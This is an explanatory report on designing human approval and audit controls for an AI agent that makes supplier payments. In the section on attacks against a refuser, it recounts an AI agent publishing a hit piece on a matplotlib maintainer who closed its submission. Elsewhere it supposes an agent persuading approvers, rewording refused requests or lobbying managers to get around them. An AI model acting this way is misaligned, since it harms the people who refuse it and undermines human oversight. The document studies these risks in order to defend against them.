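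People can also get round a cap without changing it. An employee who can mark accounts as verified can exempt a payment from all four limits, and one who can set up a second agent may give it a new allowance. Computer staff at the port in Madagascar bypassed the random draw without altering it, by switching off the message that fed declarations into it. KPMG advises managers to ask who can create, deploy or modify agents, and how the company approves and monitors that authority.

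The limits should apply to the account that receives the money, whoever sends it. Otherwise the agent could get around them by persuading an employee to make the payment by hand.

### Making one refusal count

A single refusal blocks a request in this company, but that is much less useful if the agent can go back to the person who refused. In the beta-binomial model with *q* = 10% and *ρ* = 0.3, all three approvers consent to 1.9% of harmful requests, and exactly two consent to another 5.4%. If the agent can keep talking to the third approver and persuades them half the time (an invented figure), 4.6% of harmful requests get through instead of 1.9%.

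A refusal should end the request. Only someone who receives no messages from the agent should be able to reopen it, and only because of a new fact from an independent channel, such as a phone call to the supplier. The approver who refused should see the new fact and have a chance to reply.

The agent may also retry a refused request with different wording. The software should link requests by details that are hard to disguise, such as the account number, supplier and invoice number. Once an approver has refused an account number for one supplier, the software should block it for every other supplier. It should also flag a refused payment of $90,000 that comes back as three payments of $30,000. Some of these links will be false alarms, but dismissing one takes only a few minutes.

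Later approvers should see earlier refusals and the reasons for them, even though colleagues' approvals are hidden. Copying a mistaken approval may let a fraud through, whereas copying a mistaken refusal causes a delay. To keep some independence, approvers can record a provisional answer before they see the refusals.

### How one dissenter affects a group

The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s how much difference one dissenter can make. In his experiments, students said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth (*Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch 1955). All but one of the students in each group were working with Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials.

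People make mistakes less than 1% of the time when they judge such lines without pressure. The 123 students he tested this way gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did. Asch then varied the group:

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| One person giving a wrong answer | 3.6% |
| Two people giving the same wrong answer | 13.6% |
| Three people giving the same wrong answer | 31.8% |
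| A larger group, with one partner who answered correctly | About a quarter as many as without the partner |
| A larger group, with one dissenter whose answers were even further from the truth | 9% |

Groups of up to 15 had little more effect than groups of three. The last row suggests that a refusal could help other approvers resist even if the reason given is poor.

Asch also tested what happened when students lost a partner after six trials. When the partner began agreeing with the majority, the students made about as many errors as if they had never had a partner. When the partner left the room for an appointment, errors rose less. By analogy, an agent that persuades a refuser may do more harm than one that waits until the refuser is away. The company should therefore keep the original refusal and its reason visible even if the refuser later agrees.

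The basic result still holds. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern. Participants answered wrongly 33% of the time when five others had agreed on the wrong line, and 25% of the time when correct answers earned money. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed to the group's. The group was always unanimous, so these results don't confirm the effect of a dissenter.

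Franzen and Mader also review earlier studies of payment, which had conflicting results. In one, Baron and colleagues found that rewards for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones. Spotting a skilful forgery is hard, so approvers with a lot at stake might rely on each other more.

Asch's results transfer only partly to payments. His students answered aloud among strangers and had no professional duty to be right, whereas approvers can work at separate screens and may lose their jobs over a bad payment. The students could also see the correct answer, so a dissenter mainly made it easier for them to say it. An approver who believes a forged letter doesn't know the correct answer and needs the refuser's evidence, for example that the account number differs from the one on the contract. Asch's percentages therefore can't predict how many approvers a refusal would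 save from a mistake.

### When an agent attacks the person who refused

Refusing can have unpleasant consequences. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, as a volunteer. In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because matplotlib requires each contribution to involve a human who understands it.

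The agent then searched for information about Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the post presented invented details as fact. Willison (2026) noted on February 12 that the agent had also linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, telling Shambaugh to "Judge the code, not the coder". The agent later apologised.

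The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. The operator also released what were said to be the agent's instructions, which included "Don't stand down" and a warning not to let humans or other AIs bully it. In a later post, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Willison thought the behaviour plausible for this kind of agent, but pointed out that anyone could easily prompt an agent to do the same.

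The attack did not get the code accepted. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worth having. But by Shambaugh's informal estimate, about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its post. This suggests that the agent had most success with people who had heard only its version.

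An employee could be more vulnerable than a volunteer, because the agent could complain to the employee's manager. The company can prevent much of this by blocking the agent from publishing anything or writing to managers about approvers, since it needs to do neither. The company can also tell the agent that a request has failed without revealing who refused it. If a complaint still reaches the internal auditor, the auditor should read it alongside the refuser's reasons.

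One case can't show how often agents behave like this. But the operator's reported instructions were in ordinary English and contained no request to harm anyone, so a company could give its payments agent similar instructions without expecting trouble.

### Reports from refusers and suppliers

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but approvers who have been deceived won't know there is anything to report. Reports therefore have to come from approvers who refused and from outsiders, such as a supplier still waiting for payment.

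People who refuse shouldn't have to file a separate report. The software can send every refusal to the internal auditor, along with the reason and any answer of "unsure". One person then sees every department's doubts.

Suppliers need a phone number and address that reach the auditor without going through the agent. Many unpaid suppliers will assume the company is slow to pay and may not complain for weeks, so the auditor could send each supplier a monthly list of payments with the last four digits of the account that received them. A supplier's bookkeeper could spot a wrong account on the list without suspecting fraud. If the first false payment goes out just after the auditor sends a list, nearly a month may pass before the next one, but the $120,000 cap limits the loss until then.

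### Protecting people who report

Someone who knows about a problem may keep quiet for fear of retaliation. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model an employer who relies on a witness to report a wrongdoer. The wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness if the employer intervenes.

If the employer investigates after every report and never otherwise, an investigation proves that the witness talked. The wrongdoer can then threaten to punish the witness if there is an investigation. If the witness stays silent, there is none, so the wrongdoer never has to carry out the threat. An employer who responds too predictably to reports therefore stops receiving them.

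The solution is to make investigations less revealing, by sometimes investigating without a report and sometimes not acting on one. Suppose the witness reports in 10% of cases, and the employer investigates 80% of the time after a report and 20% of the time without one (invented figures). The chance that an investigation followed a report is then:

- (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

The witness now risks less by reporting, because silence no longer guarantees safety. The wrongdoer also has to punish some witnesses who said nothing, or the threat will stop deterring reports. But the employer has to investigate some innocent people and leave one report in five unanswered.

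Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested a related idea in a phone survey about harassment by supervisors, with 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. For some of them, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a worker could always say that the computer had made the complaint.

| Behaviour by supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with random complaints |
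|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% |

The increases are in complaints workers meant to make, estimated by removing the automatic ones. If the computer turns a share *g* of answers into complaints and the survey records complaints from a share *y* of workers, the share who meant to complain is (*y* − *g*) ÷ (1 − *g*). With *g* = 20% and *y* = 28%, for example, it is 10%. The employer learns how common the problem is, but can't punish a supervisor over a single complaint, because it may be automatic. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the names of workers' teams had a statistically clear effect on its own.

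A company could protect people who refuse requests in a similar way. If approvers refused 3% of requests and the software returned another 3% at random for an extra check, about half of the returned requests would not have been refused by anyone. Neither the agent nor the manager who introduced it could tell which ones. The auditor could, so genuine refusals would still take effect. The extra checks would delay about three sound requests in every 100.

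Random investigations protect people better against a manager than against the agent. Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that these investigations discourage threats partly by making them burdensome to carry out. A manager can't punish a whole department without attracting attention, but an agent could send hostile messages to every approver with almost no effort. It is therefore more useful to stop the agent from contacting approvers after they refuse than to try to deter it.

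### AI systems as extra reviewers

An AI reviewer can read all 100 large requests a day without getting tired, compare each account number with the contract, and refuse a request at six on a Friday evening as readily as on Monday morning. It could also check whether the agent has told treasury and purchasing different things. People do these jobs badly when they are busy.

The main weakness is that AI models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed more if they shared a developer or basic design, and if they were individually more accurate. Buying the two best models may therefore give a company less independence than it expects. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right,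 so good models tend to choose them.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar problem in systems that grade work against written criteria. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge. Having the models put more effort into each answer did not solve the problem, and neither did using more expensive versions. The researchers could not separate the effects of shared training, disagreement among the human graders and several other possible causes.

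An AI reviewer can also be swayed, much as a person can.

How much the AI reviewer adds depends on how many of the harmful requests that fool all three approvers it catches. If it misses 20% of them, the share of harmful requests that gets through falls from 1.9% to 0.4%. If it misses 90%, because it reads the same forged documents in the same way, the share falls only to 1.7%. The company can't predict this miss rate from the reviewer's score on an ordinary accuracy test.

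The safest arrangement lets the AI reviewer block requests but still requires every human approval. A mistaken or swayed reviewer then leaves the company no worse protected than before, if the human approvers check as carefully as they did without it. They may not, since nurses in the double-checking trial worked less carefully when they knew a colleague would check after them. The software should therefore show approvers the AI reviewer's objections but not tell them when it has passed a request. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 2% of sound requests, staff would have about two a day to look at, and each should go to someone who can check the facts without asking either AI system.

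## Testing whether the approvals work

A company can't know how well its approvers perform until somebody sends them a harmful request. Auditors ask whether a control is well designed, meaning that it would stop the problem if people followed it, and whether it operated, meaning that people did follow it. A rule that three employees must approve every change of bank details after reading the agent's summary is badly designed even if they follow it perfectly, because the summary could mislead all three. A rule that requires a phone call may be well designed but fail to operate because nobody makes the call.

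A log of 500 approved requests can't show whether the design would stop a harmful request or whether approvers check independently. If none of the 500 was harmful, the design was never tested. The log also records the same click whether or not the approver phoned the supplier. Similarly, signatures would not have shown how rarely the nurses in Sydney checked independently.

COSO's guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett et al., 2026) treats a company as relying on AI if its managers approve entries using only the AI's output, but not if someone redoes the work for all the entries or a sample. Three approvers who read only the agent's summary are relying on the agent, so an auditor would also need evidence about the agent, including its instructions and model version.

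### Running seeded requests

A seeded request is one that the company knows to be bad and places among real ones, to measure how often approvers catch it. The internal auditor could run the test like this:

1. The auditor writes each request and notes beforehand which check should expose it. The forgeries imitate real fraud attempts and range from crude to excellent.
2. A separate copy of the agent's model writes the most persuasive case it can for each request, within the real agent's limits on length. Without this, the test would show whether approvers notice forgeries, but not whether they can resist the agent. Some requests should contain no forgery at all, only a bad argument for skipping a check.
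3. The software sends the same request to three approvers separately and saves their provisional answers. It collects all three even if one person refuses, because the auditor needs to know what the others would have done. The approvers then talk and give final answers as usual.
4. The auditor records each person's failures, each pair's joint failures and the failures of all three, for provisional and final answers separately.
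5. The auditor also plants some odd-looking but sound requests. Otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The results give an estimate of the correlation used in the earlier calculations. If two approvers wrongly consent to shares *q₁* and *q₂* of the seeded requests, and both consent to a share *J₂*, the correlation is:

- *ρ* = (*J₂* − *q₁q₂*) ÷ √[*q₁*(1 − *q₁*) × *q₂*(1 − *q₂*)]

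For example, suppose two approvers each wrongly approve 30 of 300 seeded requests, and 11 of those requests are the same. If their errors were independent, we would expect only three shared errors. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.3, but with so few shared errors, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.6.

The estimate also depends on the mix of requests. A set that includes both obvious forgeries and very convincing ones will produce a higher correlation than a set of uniform quality, so the auditor should compare results only between sets with a similar mix.

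### Keeping a seeded request from going through

If all three approvers consent to a seeded request, the company must make sure that no money leaves. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, faced a similar problem when they planted old mammograms among those of real patients. They gave the images fictitious names and numbers and blocked them from official interpretation. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report.

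Just before it releases money or changes the supplier file, the payments company could check each request against a secret list of seeded ones and block any that match. Neither the agent nor the approvers should be able to read the list. As a second safeguard, the false account can belong to the company itself, so that a payment released by mistake comes straight back. The bank's name check would reveal this, so the software would have to show the treasury employee a prepared reply. The auditor should first test the block with a $1 payment, then confirm every day that it stopped each seeded request.

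The test must not disrupt real work either. Payments to the supplier's genuine account should continue, and refusals of seeded requests should not count towards the three that stop the agent for the day. The auditor should use suppliers who have agreed to take part, because a careful approver will phone them.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. They should refuse and report anything suspicious, even if they think it is a test. They should also ignore anyone who says a strange request is "only a test", because a thief could say that too.

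### How many seeded requests a company needs

If the true chance of a joint failure is *J*, the chance of seeing none in *n* seeded requests is (1 − *J*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *J* that makes this chance 5%:

- upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Seeded requests without a joint failure | 95% upper bound on joint failure |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
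| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Finding no joint failures in 300 trials is therefore consistent with a joint failure rate of up to about 1%. It would be strong evidence against the 1.9% rate calculated earlier for correlated approvers, which would produce no failures in 300 trials only about 0.3% of the time. But it can't show that the rate is as low as the 0.1% for independent approvers. One joint failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound to 1.6%, and five would raise it to 3.5%.

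The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. The auditor would learn much less from sending ten forged letters 30 times each than from sending 300 different ones. A new version of the agent may be more persuasive than the one the auditor tested. Emett and colleagues recommend reassessing risks before a significant change to a model takes effect, including changes made by its vendor.

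The company makes 100 large payments a day, and adding one seeded request each working day would reach 300 in about 14 months. Changes of bank details are harder to test because there are only about 500 a year. Adding 300 seeded ones would take 250 hours of staff time at 50 minutes each, and more than a third of the requests approvers saw would be fake. One every two weeks would be manageable, but a year without a joint failure would only show that the joint failure rate was probably below 11%. The company could combine results from several offices or years if their procedures and agents were similar enough.

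### Planted tumours and planted weapons

Testing approvers in a training session may save time but could give a misleading result, as a study by Evans and colleagues shows. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%).

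Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, where half the cases had cancer, and missed only 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic. The sitting differed from clinical work in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. If three independent approvers showed the same gap, their joint failure rate would be 0.2% in a training session and 2.7% in real work. Each planted case in the clinic had only one reader, so the study did not measure joint failures there.

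Many airports continually test their screeners with software that projects stored images of bombs, guns and knives onto X-rays of real bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who miss too many threats. However, some of the images look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. An auditor who tests approvers can check for the same problem by asking them after each test whether they had guessed that it was a test.

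Tests might also keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group in which people searched 1,000 X-rays of luggage, only 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and told people how they had done on those blocks. People then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they raised more false alarms. Later studies found that the effect of such a block wears off within a few dozen images.

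Chen and Howe instead tried a steady stream of planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the experiments gave no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with a target from those without. Making approvers more suspicious may still be worthwhile if a wrongful approval does far more harm than a delay. But to reach 44%, a company with 100 large payments a day would have to add about 79 fake ones daily, which is impractical.

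The planted requests should also cover each kind of fraud. In the work that Chen and Howe review, frequent tools in the pictures helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of pictures did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting padded invoices is therefore unlikely to keep approvers alert to false bank accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, but 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time.

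About one seeded request per 100 real ones seems a reasonable starting point for large payments. The radiologists still missed 30% of cancers when cancers appeared at roughly that rate, so the company should expect seeding to measure approvers' performance more than improve it.

### Phishing tests at a hospital

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link, resemble a forged supplier letter more than an X-ray does. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed simulated attacks on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Each month for eight months, employees received one of ten fake emails. The researchers randomly assigned each employee to receive one of four kinds of training after a click, or to a control group that saw only an error page.

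Training reduced the average failure rate by just 1.7 percentage points. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. People who had recently taken the compulsory annual course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Those who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

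The choice of email mattered far more. A fake request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and a fake notice of a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An auditor could therefore make approvers seem to improve by sending easier tests. To measure a change fairly, the auditor should send the same requests to people with and without the training.

The average failure rate across the ten emails was 12.6%, so three employees who failed independently would all click 0.2% of the time. If three random employees had instead received the same email, chosen at random from the ten, we can roughly estimate that all three would have clicked about 0.6% of the time. The variation between emails alone implies a correlation of about 0.08 between employees' failures. An agent that sends all three the same persuasive summary would probably produce a higher correlation.

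By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. This is close to the figure of about 65% that would be expected if each email had fooled a random set of people, so the failures were not confined to a small group of careless staff. Replacing the approvers who fail the first few tests would therefore achieve little.

Other studies of training are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees, found that in the group offered training after a click, 801 people fell for two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in an equally large group without training.

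The training may even have made them overconfident. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain and Jost (2024) found that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat, since few read the material.

For a payments company, this favours small, regular tests over an annual course. Each test should end with one sentence on what would have exposed the request, such as "The supplier's phone number was on page 2 of the contract." The company shouldn't expect much from training itself. If training cut each approver's failure rate from 10% to 8.3%, the joint failure rate at a correlation of 0.3 would fall from 1.9% to 1.5%. Giving one approver an independent channel would cut the joint rate to about 0.4%.

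### Warning signs in ordinary records

Seeded requests are too rare to reveal a problem quickly, so the auditor should also watch the ordinary records. Each of the usual warning signs can have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Approvers consent to nearly everything | Nearly all the requests are sound | Compare with their results on seeded requests |
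| Reviews get shorter | Approvers have gained experience, or the form has improved | Check whether the time is long enough for the required phone call |
| Reasons echo the agent's wording | The agent described the facts correctly, or staff use standard phrases | Look for a fact that was not in the agent's summary |
| Someone refuses, then the request succeeds elsewhere | The first approver was mistaken, or someone corrected the request | Look for a new fact from an independent channel |

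The approval rate is the least informative of these measures. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect team approves 99.9% of requests and a team that never reads them approves 100%. At 100 requests a day, the two teams would differ by one refusal every ten working days.

Review times are more useful. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which, as targets became rarer, people looked at fewer objects and decided faster that no target was present. An approver whose review time falls from six minutes to 40 seconds may also be checking less. The auditor should look at each approver's times separately, since an average can hide one person who has stopped checking.

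Copied reasons from approvers deserve attention, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial showed. But if the company punishes copied wording, approvers will rephrase it. They would find it harder to fake the account number that the supplier read out.

### What COSO and the EU AI Act ask for

COSO released its guidance on February 23, 2026, according to Deloitte. The guidance is voluntary and comes fairly close to recommending seeded requests. Emett and colleagues suggest "simulated adversarial exercises" and reviews of how well the people who operate controls perform. They advise companies to treat an AI's output as a claim that needs evidence, and to separate the people who configure the AI from those who review its work. For forecasts and other judgements, they call reviewers' competence and independence critical.

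The guidance doesn't require reviewers to get any evidence from outside the AI's reach. One of its sample measures is the percentage of decisions with a reviewer's sign-off, which would be 100% even if three approvers signed off on everything without reading it. In another example, an AI system posts accounting entries by itself when its confidence is high enough and sends the rest to a person. The AI's confidence therefore helps determine which entries people see, although the guidance warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong.

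The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its oversight rule covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring and credit scoring. A supplier-payments agent probably falls outside it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Awareness alone may not help much, since knowing that an argument came from an AI made little difference to people's opinions.

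Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

"Separately" requires less than it seems to. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, states that one of the two people may be the system's own operator and that automatic log entries of the two verifications could be sufficient. Two employees could therefore look at the same match on the same screen, one after the other, and appear to comply. The rule allows them to check the face against another source but doesn't clearly require it.

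None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

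Regulators also have to decide how to test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that two people signed, but it would take an experiment to show whether they would have caught a false match.

Neither COSO nor Article 14 explicitly requires approvers to be independent of the system's influence. A company that wants this independence has to write it into its own policy. For example, the policy could require each approval of a new bank account to be based on at least one fact that the agent did not supply.
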